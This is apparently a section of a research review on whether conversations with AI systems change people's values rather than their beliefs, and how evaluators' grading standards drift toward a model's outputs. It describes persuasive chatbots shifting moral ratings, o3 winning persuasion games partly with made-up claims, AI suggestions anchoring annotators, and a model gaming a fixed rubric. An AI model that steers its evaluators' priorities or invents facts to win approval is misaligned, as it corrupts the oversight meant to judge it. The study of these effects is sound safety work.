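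If content is usually the stronger route, accuracy tests may catch more influence than the example of the two designs suggests, at least when the new beliefs are false. But belief importance isn't quite the same as a value. A reader may rate the incentive to work as more important because they care more about work, or because the article convinced them that this bill would affect how many people work, which is a belief about the bill. The measure of content, in turn, can pick up values as well as beliefs. One of Slothuus's items attributed people's need for welfare to a lack of "proper moral standards", and agreeing with it expresses a moral judgment as well as a belief about causes.

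### What mediation analysis can't establish

These studies use mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researcher checks whether the article affects the importance ratings, whether the ratings predict opinion, and whether the article's effect on opinion shrinks after accounting for the ratings. Slothuus's data met these conditions for several measures.

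The researchers assigned the articles at random but not the importance ratings, so people may have formed an opinion first and then adjusted their ratings to justify it. For example, the job article might make readers support the bill because they like the minister it quotes. When asked what matters in welfare policy, they might then say work incentives, because that fits the position they have just taken. The ratings would not have changed their opinion, but they would still pass all three checks. If half the variation in ratings within each group came from people's opinions and the other half from random noise, accounting for the ratings would cut the article's apparent effect by half, which is close to the reduction Slothuus found.

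Something else, such as a mood that makes readers less sympathetic to people on welfare, might also affect both the ratings and the opinion. The route that researchers measure more precisely also tends to look stronger. Slothuus used four questions to measure whether people blamed welfare recipients but only one for each importance rating, which would tend to make the content route look stronger. The finding that content mattered more in the 2012 experiment is therefore weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of participants.

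Slothuus also points out that participants rated importance and content only after reading, so the study shows differences between groups but not changes within people. Random assignment makes it likely that the articles caused those differences, but the ratings don't show how many readers changed their priorities or by how much.

### How often people change without a persuader

Another problem with measuring people before and after a message is that some will change their answers anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order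 of the patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

The researchers analyzed responses from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants reversed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 percent of the time, although nobody was trying to persuade them. Reversals were less common when nearly all the features favored one patient than when some favored each.

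In a study with one measurement before a message and one after, random variation in answers would often look like persuasion. Someone who gives their less usual answer at random 20 percent of the time will contradict themselves in 32 percent of such pairs, because they can slip on either occasion. The problem is worst for people who are almost undecided. An evaluator with a weight of 0.55 on speed, just below the flip point for the two software designs, might choose B on Monday and A on Tuesday without having changed.

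Not all the changes were noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much each feature counted. The longer the time between two sessions, the more a person's models differed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers also trained models to predict people's choices, and these did worse for the unstable participants.

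Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't show why someone changed. A participant who starts using fewer features might have decided that the others don't matter, or might be saving effort by the third session. If an AI system had been explaining the cases, an observer could easily have attributed either change to it.

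### Fixing the facts

The kidney experiment suggests a better test. The researchers specified the facts about each patient, so participants had less room to disagree about them. A change in how much weight participants gave a feature was therefore more likely to be a change in priorities. A researcher could add a persuader for some participants and compare them with participants who had none.

For the software evaluator, the researcher would invent designs and tell participants to accept the designs' scores as true. Each choice would be between a faster design and a more private one. If the faster design scores *x* points higher on speed and the other scores *y* points higher on privacy, an evaluator who gives speed weight *w* and privacy weight 1 − *w* is indifferent when *wx* = (1 − *w*)*y*, or *w* = *y*/(*x* + *y*). The researcher would narrow down *w* by keeping *x* at 4 and varying *y*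 across choices.

| Privacy advantage of the other design | Weight on speed needed to choose the faster design | Choice at 0.4 | Choice at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 0.33 | Faster | Faster |
| 3 | Above 0.43 | More private | Faster |
| 5 | Above 0.56 | More private | Faster |
| 8 | Above 0.67 | More private | Faster |
| 10 | Above 0.71 | More private | More private |

After this measurement, the researcher randomly assigns some participants to talk to an AI system that argues for speed or tells stories about slow software. The rest read something unrelated or wait. Everyone then chooses between new invented designs, immediately and again some weeks later. If the average weight rises from 0.42 to 0.55 in the AI group and from 0.42 to 0.45 in the comparison group, the system's estimated effect is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10. Subtracting the comparison group's change corrects for fatigue, practice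 and ordinary drift, as long as researchers measure both groups at the same intervals.

The researcher must also check that evaluators accept the scores, because one who thinks all privacy claims are inflated will otherwise look like one who has stopped caring about privacy. The researcher could tell evaluators that a score of 8 means 20 in 1,000 users will have their data exposed, and later ask how many in 1,000 they expect to be exposed by a design with that score. Someone who answers "about 300" hasn't accepted the stated figure, while someone who answers 20 but has begun to choose faster designs has probably changed their weights.

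The test would be stronger if the researcher randomly assigned participants to receive different kinds of messages. One group could receive only a factual correction about some real products, another only an appeal to care about speed, a third both, and a fourth neither. The researcher would measure beliefs with questions about the real products and weights with choices between the invented ones. Random assignment of each kind of message avoids the main weakness of mediation analysis.

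### What could still go wrong

People may bring in beliefs that the researcher didn't rule out. In the kidney experiment, someone might read that a patient used to drink heavily and suspect that the patient will neglect the new kidney, even though the description already states the chance of rejection and the years of life gained. Their choice would look like disapproval of drinking, but it would be partly based on a medical prediction.

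The stated scores also don't cover the benefits of speed. A participant who accepts every score may still have learned from the stories that waiting is stressful, and so want speed more as a way to avoid stress. The researcher could reduce this problem by also stating how anxious each design makes its users.

Some shifts may be temporary changes in attention. If the stories only make someone think more about waiting, the weight that person gives to speed may rise for ten minutes and fall back by the next day. The later measurement would show this, but people who drop out before then may differ from those who stay. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants, and only 132 of those who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

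Persuasion may also make people choose more consistently without changing their priorities. In the usual statistical models of choice, a person who chooses more consistently has larger estimated coefficients on every feature. The researcher should therefore look at speed's coefficient relative to privacy's, because a rise in both by the same proportion isn't a change in priorities. Participants may also guess what the study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants.

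### What result would settle the matter

The clearest evidence that value change is distinct from belief change would be if the two messages had different effects. The factual correction would change people's beliefs about the real products but not their choices between invented designs. The appeal to care about speed would change those choices without affecting beliefs about the real products, and people would still report every stated score correctly. If the new weights also lasted for weeks and carried over to other products, an overseer would have good reason to think that a system can change values without changing beliefs about the options, and that an accuracy test doesn't detect this.

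The opposite result, in which the appeal affects choices about real products but not choices between invented designs with the same features, would favor the accuracy test. The apparent change in values would then probably be a change in beliefs about the real products, and checking those beliefs would be enough to detect it. A mixed result, in which fixing the facts removes only part of the shift, is quite likely. Developers could measure the rest to learn how much influence an accuracy test misses.

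No result would convince someone who holds that ultimate tastes never change, but an overseer doesn't need to settle that question. If the weights people give to different considerations change while they accept all the facts in the task, a fact-checker examining the system's claims about the software will find nothing wrong, whatever explains the change.

An experiment like this would show how a message affects a group, but an overseer judging one evaluator needs to know how it affected that person. Suppose 20 percent of people switch on a close choice without talking to the system, and 30 percent switch after talking to it. If the conversation never stops anyone from switching, about two-thirds of those who switched after talking to the system would have done so anyway. The overseer would know that the system had changed some people's choices but couldn't tell from a single switch whether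 it had changed this evaluator's.

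## What conversations with AI have been found to change

Even the experiments closest to this test omit part of it. One measured moral verdicts before and after people talked to a persuasive chatbot, but left most facts of each case open. Another measured general values, but used AI systems that were not set up to persuade anyone. The largest measured beliefs, attitudes or actions, all of which can change while a person's values stay the same.

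### Moral ratings after five minutes of conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behavior, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. For each act, participants rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

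The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

| What the chatbot did | Participants | Mean rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
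| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed an unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The top row has fewer people because many participants never gave a low enough first rating. The largest standardized effect is 2.069 in the article's abstract but 2.269 in its main text, so the raw means are a safer guide. The arguments for strictness raised ratings by 1.25 points at first, and the arguments for leniency lowered them by 0.5.

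### Ratings that might have drifted anyway

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, but ratings tend to move that way anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually high rating today will probably give a lower one next time, because the first was partly due to chance. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The average rating didn't change after the unrelated conversations, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out in the average.

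To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the unrelated conversations into those that started above 5 and those below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate shifts, although the check on the stricter ratings involved only about two dozen people.

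The two-week result is less secure. Teng and colleagues concluded that the persuasion had lasted because the persuaded ratings held steady from the end of the conversations to two weeks later, while the high ratings from the unrelated conversations fell. But the same pattern would appear if persuaded ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 during the conversation and stayed there, while unpersuaded ratings stayed at 7.5 that day and drifted down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The two sets of ratings would then end up identical. A better check would compare how much each set changed between its first rating and its rating at two weeks.

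The researchers also calculated a persuasion index, which at two weeks was 0.158 for the discussed acts and 0.030 for the others. But for the discussed acts, any movement in the chatbot's direction, which was usually toward the middle, counts as positive. For the other acts, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so much of the drift toward the middle cancels out. Regression to the mean could therefore produce a difference in the index even if the persuasion had worn off.

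### A changed value or a changed picture of the case

Even the immediate shifts may not be changes in values. A one-sentence description leaves almost everything about a case open, and the chatbot's instructions encouraged it to fill in the gaps. It was supposed to argue for leniency by bringing up motives, pressure, missing information and whether the harm could be undone, and for strictness by emphasizing foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties of a role and how many people the act affected.

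A participant who starts to wonder whether the company's owner pressured the manager may picture the manager differently, and could then think this promotion less immoral while caring about fairness as much as before. In the example of the two software designs, that would be like revising design B's privacy score without changing the weight on privacy. A reminder that managers have special duties seems closer to a change in values, because it might lead someone to give those duties more weight, but we can't tell from the ratings which of these effects occurred.

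Comparing judgments across cases might have helped show whether participants' values had changed. Three of the eight acts involved favoritism: the manager promoting a relative, a judge taking a case with a friend as the defendant, and a player passing only to close friends. Someone who had come to care more about impartiality should have judged all three more harshly, including any they hadn't discussed. Teng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

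Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot had a small immediate effect on these ratings, as measured by the persuasion index, but the effect was gone after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality rather than punishment, and people can think an act is worse without wanting a harsher penalty. Still, a deep change in values would probably affect more than the question the chatbot was meant to influence.

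Participants found the persuasive chatbots and those that discussed unrelated topics about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers concluded that people hadn't noticed the influence. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them without finding it more convincing than one that chats about pets. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a more direct test.

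### A questionnaire about values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) avoided the problem of reinterpreted cases by asking people about themselves. They used the PVQ-RR, a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Respondents read 57 short portraits of people with different goals and rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three portraits measure each of 19 values, which fall into four broad groups.

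| Group | What people high in it care about | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Success, status, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, following social rules | Social |
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of friends, strangers and nature | Social |

Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then calculated

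(4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2,

where O, E, C and T are the person's adjusted scores for the four groups, in the order of the table. The 4 and 3 are the numbers of portraits in the two personal groups. A score of zero means that personal and social values matter equally to the person, and a positive score means that personal values matter more.

In the experiment, 200 adults in the United States completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real request for advice posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and completed a different third of the questionnaire, so nobody saw the same portrait twice. In a preliminary study of 100 people, scores from each third correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire. Every request involved a conflict between personal and social interests. In one, a person was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay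 with a partner who liked where they lived.

In the middle round, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The instructions didn't name particular values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text that restated considerations from the request. The researchers had made this text by combining answers from the same models. It appeared on the same screen as the conversations, but participants couldn't reply to it.

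This is a stricter control than a chat about pets. Both groups thought about the same dilemma, read AI-written text about it and gave advice, so those activities can't explain a difference between them. But the conversations added a median of 3.7 minutes, and people might have shifted as much after spending that time thinking or talking to a friend.

### A shift that faded by the next task

Compared with the control group, participants moved toward personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These shifts equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of participants' starting scores. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points, which alone adds about 0.24 to the overall score. Participants' unadjusted ratings of concern for others barely fell. They mainly came to see more of themselves in portraits of people who wanted success and influence.

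After the next request, which everyone handled without AI, the shift had largely disappeared, with differences from the control group between −0.06 and 0.08. But with 50 people per group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 points, so it could easily have missed a lasting shift of 0.2.

This is better evidence of an effect on values than the moral ratings are, because new facts about a stranger's job offer have little bearing on whether you resemble an ambitious person. However, the effect may only have been on which values came to mind. Rahman and colleagues interpret it as a temporary change in which values are active during a judgment, while a person's broader priorities usually take years to change.

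The researchers suggest that the models may have pushed people toward personal values because their outputs tend to reflect Western, individualistic priorities. This is plausible, but it relies on earlier audits of what such models write rather than an analysis of these conversations. The researchers also didn't score whether participants' advice favored personal or social interests, so the shift in questionnaire answers may not have changed anyone's recommendation. Participants did, however, reuse words and ideas from their own conversations.

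A temporary shift in values could still matter when evaluators give feedback right after an explanation, because the AI system keeps the reward even if their old priorities return ten minutes later.

### Deliberate attempts to change people's values

Psychologists were changing people's answers to values questionnaires long before chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles. Most participants were university students, and most of the experiments tried to make them care more about the welfare of others. The interventions drew attention to particular values, for example by asking people to analyze their reasons for holding them. The review concluded that values can be changed deliberately. Rahman and colleagues describe the effects as small to medium, about the same size as the effects in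 their own study.

Russo and colleagues distinguish making a value more accessible from making it more important. Unscrambling sentences about the environment, for example, can bring concern for nature to mind and affect what someone does next, even if nature doesn't usually matter much to them. If asked about their values right away, they may also rate nature as more important than they otherwise would. Russo and colleagues think a lasting change requires the person to build the new priority into how they see everyday events, which is more likely when the influence is gradual and repeated.

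On this account, Rahman and colleagues' result is what one would expect from a single conversation that wasn't meant to change anyone. There is less evidence about lasting effects. Seven of the 25 experiments didn't measure values beforehand, and only two measured them weeks or months later. Rahman and colleagues cite one 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable after four weeks, so brief interventions can sometimes have lasting effects. Someone who consults an AI assistant every day receives the gradual, repeated influence that Russo and colleagues describe, but neither chatbot experiment tested its effects.

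### Persuasion through facts

There is stronger evidence that AI systems change beliefs, largely by supplying facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

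| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one, so regression to the mean explains little of the effect. A single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points. In the same researchers' earlier experiments, published in 2024, the reduction lasted at least two months.

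*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a smaller study, similarly found that people were more likely to reverse their initial position when an AI system's answer contained more citations, key facts and statistics. If most AI persuasion works this way, an accuracy test will catch much of the harmful kind.

But conspiracy beliefs are a poor test of whether AI systems can change values. When Costello and colleagues told the AI not to use evidence, it used stories, analogies and sympathy for people caught up in the events, such as victims of the September 11 attacks. This did little to change conspiracy beliefs, but sympathy for victims isn't evidence about who killed them. Stories about frustrated users, like the explanation that focused on people waiting for slow software, could be much more effective at changing how much someone cares about speed.

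Moral and political evaluations also made up only 6.2 percent of the AI's distinct claims in the first experiment and 1.7 percent in the second. The researchers asked participants how important the theory was to their view of the world, but only before the conversation. They therefore found that people became less confident in the theories, but could not tell whether the theories came to matter less to them.

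### Persuading people to act

Facts seem to matter less when the goal is to get people to act. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. AI systems tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

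The researchers also asked how much people had learned and how strongly they supported the petition. Versions of the conversation that taught people more also changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies), but learning had almost no relationship with signing the petition (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures.

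Even if new facts didn't produce the signatures, new values may not have either. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, unlike the effect on attitudes, which was concentrated among those who didn't. Many of the extra signers may therefore have acted on values they already held. The strategies included helping people plan how they would sign, asking for gradually larger commitments, and getting them to imagine regretting it if they didn't sign. All of these can work without changing what anyone cares about.

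The lack of correlation is also less informative than the size of the studies suggests, because it was measured across versions of the conversation rather than across individuals. The second study had only eight versions, and all of them raised signatures by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. With so few versions and such similar effects, a real connection between learning and signing would be hard to detect.

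When an AI system gets a reward each time someone clicks "approve", the click may be more like signing a petition than holding an attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such a system could get more approvals by prompting people who are already inclined to approve, without changing their beliefs or values, though the researchers didn't study evaluators.

### From fixed values to people's own

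*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether persuaders change what people value. In the study's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

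The researchers arranged the effects so that the target would prefer proposal C at first, B with full information, and A, the persuader's choice, after learning two particular facts but not certain others. A persuader can therefore win by telling the truth selectively, without changing the target's values.

The game had three versions. In the first, the target was a computer program with fixed values that responded only to facts about the proposals. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned, and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Some persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, and others had to find this out.

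| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed values | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

To see why people were easier to persuade than the program, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts. When people used their own values, o3 persuaded them in 66 percent of games overall, but it would have persuaded the program in only 12 percent. The researchers take this gap as a sign that persuaders were probably changing how people weighed the proposals' effects.

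That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The gap was 49 points when people used assigned values, which they had a financial reason to stick to, and only 5 points larger when they used their own. For human persuaders, the gap grew by 7 points, from 34 to 41.

Other differences between people and the program could account for much of the gap. If two proposals were equally good by its values, the program kept its original choice, but a person could agree to the persuader's choice without giving anything up. People also heard claims that were not included in the program's calculation. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 said that 2 percent of the revenue from its preferred proposal would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, a plan that was not in the game's description. Someone who believed this had a new reason to prefer the proposal even if they cared no more about the ocean than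 before.

The survey was also a weak measure of people's values. The researchers kept only games in which the target's first choice, made before any persuasion, was the one their survey answers predicted. Among games played with people's own values, this left 146 of 370 completed games, or 39 percent. Random guessing among three proposals would match about a third of the time. Only 41 of the remaining games had o3 as the persuader. If the survey mismeasured what people cared about, the program's simulated choices were based on the wrong values, which could create a gap even if nobody's values had changed.

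Moore and colleagues don't report a second survey after the conversations, though one would have been a more direct test. Their experiments show that o3 can get people to choose proposals that their stated values and the listed facts wouldn't lead them to choose. The experiments don't establish whether it does so by changing people's values, making things up, or benefiting from people's willingness to agree.

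### How large, how lasting and how noticeable

Rahman and colleagues provide the best estimate of a direct effect on values, a shift of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That would be enough to change many close decisions. Suppose the weight evaluators give speed follows a bell curve, and 30 percent of them care enough about speed to choose design A. If everyone's weight rose by 0.45 standard deviations, about 47 percent would choose A. But this assumes that a shift in general priorities carries over fully to a choice between two pieces of software, which the experiment didn't test. Teng and colleagues found larger shifts in some moral ratings, but these may partly reflect new assumptions about the cases.

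The two chatbot experiments may disagree about duration because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues' participants returned to cases they had discussed, so they may have remembered the chatbot's points or their own last answers. Rahman and colleagues' participants answered new questions about themselves after reading about a different dilemma. Conversations might change beliefs about particular cases lastingly but general priorities only briefly, which would also fit the two-month effect on conspiracy beliefs. However, Teng and colleagues' chatbot was trying to persuade people and Rahman and colleagues' thinking partners weren't, so a persuasive system might change general priorities for longer.

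None of these experiments asked people whether their priorities had changed, so the evidence on whether people notice such changes is indirect. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of the AI didn't predict who shifted, which suggests a developer couldn't find affected users by looking for unusually satisfied or suspicious ones. Costello and colleagues' warning made no clear difference to the effect, but their experiment could reliably detect only a drop of more than half. A warning also gives people little reason to reject good evidence, since a fact is just as true when it comes from someone trying to persuade them. People might be readier to discount a moving story if they knew a system had chosen it to change their priorities.

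### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would assign the direction of persuasion at random instead of basing it on people's first answers. Some participants would discuss a dilemma with an AI system arguing for personal interests, others with one arguing for social interests, and the rest with one that took no side. All conversations would be the same length. Regression to the mean and extra thinking time would affect every group equally, so they couldn't explain a difference between groups.

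The researchers would give participants the values questionnaire before and after the conversation, along with choices in which the facts are stipulated. Participants would also judge new cases that raised the same values, and write down their assumptions about the case they had discussed. If the groups also differed on the new cases, that would point to a change in values. A change in beliefs would be more likely if the groups differed only on the discussed case and made different assumptions about it. To find out whether people notice the influence, the researchers could ask participants how their priorities had changed and compare the answers with their scores.

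All participants would repeat the measures after the next task, two weeks later and several months later. Some would have a new conversation every week, since repeated influence is the most likely to last. The experiment would need to be much larger than previous ones. A simple comparison would need about 310 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting shift half the size of the one Rahman and colleagues found, and more to allow for dropouts.

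## How people's standards shift while they judge AI output

An evaluator's standards can also change when nobody is trying to persuade them, because people learn and adapt as they grade. Someone who has read fifty of a system's answers may understand better what a good answer needs. Or they may just have got used to the kind of answer the system gives, in which case the system has helped set the standard for judging its own answers.

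### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this change "criteria drift". They were testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers write automatic checks for language model outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool selects the checks that best match those grades.

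Nine people who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, started with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another participant, who began to wonder whether the model should list Nike as an entity when the tweet only contained "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

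Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to the way teachers revise a grading rubric as common mistakes turn up.

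One short session with nine people shows why a list of criteria written in advance is likely to be incomplete, though it can't show that criteria never settle. The hashtag case looks like learning, because the participant was considering a question that hadn't come up before. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realized that their rule was too strict for any system, or they may have lowered their standard to suit this one.

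The tool's suggestions may have shaped the criteria too. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But most of them saw the suggestions before writing any criteria, so it's hard to tell whether the suggestions matched standards they already had or gave them new ones.

### Drift or overfitting

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten people who had received nutrition advice or tutoring to write criteria for judging AI output. For each of three prompts, participants first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt. They then read three AI responses and revised their criteria or added new ones.

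Some of the criteria the dietitians added after reading the responses addressed faults in them. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after a response recommended them. Other added criteria were based on what the responses already did well. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading the responses, but an average of 1.4 afterward. The average number of criteria about making the response easy to understand rose from zero to 4.2.

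Additions like these can change the weights in a rubric without anyone deciding to. If a rubric has eight one-point criteria about diet and a dietitian adds four about readability, diet's share of the score falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, even though the dietitian may still care about diet as much as before.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Their study can't separate the two explanations, because everyone read the same responses and no comparison group spent the extra time thinking without reading any. They also didn't test whether the revised criteria produced better grades.

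### Labels that follow the model's suggestions

The influence is easier to measure when a model proposes the verdict. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, using 20 labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label usually counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels, either in a list (with or without a note that they came from AI) or already highlighted on the screen.

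| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows compare the workers who had no suggestions with those who saw a plain list. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found.

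GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose because the suggestions had changed the answers it was scored against. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the model was much better than it was. Agreement among the workers also rose, and researchers often take agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

This doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Deciding whether a remark is about "basing decisions on data" is mostly a matter of interpretation. Workers may have deferred to the suggestions because they thought the source knew better, or they may have anchored on them, starting from the suggested answer and keeping it if it seemed plausible. Schroeder and colleagues emphasize anchoring, but they also point out that suggestions can pull people's understanding of a category toward the model's. That would change people's standards, though not necessarily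 their values.

Some of the shift may have been an improvement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models label speakers' attributes, the model sometimes identified clues that human annotators had missed. For example, an Italian speaker complained that something didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

Taking the suggestions away would help separate these explanations. Workers who had deferred or anchored should go back to their usual labels on new excerpts, while workers whose understanding had changed should keep using the category more broadly. Schroeder and colleagues put each worker in only one condition, so their experiment doesn't show which happened. If a software evaluator chose design A only because the system recommended it, an overseer could fix the problem by hiding the recommendation, but that wouldn't work if the evaluator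 had already come to care more about speed.

### Ratings of an unchanged idea

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, which participants didn't know would reappear. Between rounds, the team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first-round ratings.

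On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the AI ideas 0.29 points higher in the second round, but they rated the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher. When the team subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas, the result was a loss of 0.16 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, so there was no detectable gain from the tuning.

The study is weaker evidence of drift than these figures suggest. The 0.44 rise wasn't statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original 0.29. The tuning may have worked, but the data don't separate its effect from a change in the raters. Familiarity could also have raised the repeated idea's rating more than the AI ideas' ratings, since over half of the AI ideas were new in the second round. In that case, the correction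 subtracted too much.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, counted toward the overall rating, and found no significant change in these weights. If people's priorities did stay the same, any drift was in how generously they rated. The starting-values rule would then need only a small change, because an overseer can correct for generosity without deciding whose values count.

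### Writing the rubric first

To prevent drift, an overseer can have people write the criteria before they see any output. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this for experts, who would then return to review the outputs if the budget allows. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. It likewise suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

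A rubric written before grading will omit whatever criteria people discover only by grading. For this reason, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes tools that require criteria upfront. It presents a tool that derives them from how people score examples.

Omissions do more damage when developers use the rubric for training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a medical consultation model on a fixed rubric. Its rubric score rose, but its answers got worse on criteria left out of training. Two AI judges compared the answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them.

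Developers can update the rubric during training to close such gaps, and never updating it risks lock-in. However, *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these updates respond only to behavior the system has already shown. They also let the system's outputs influence the standard again, which freezing the rubric was supposed to prevent.

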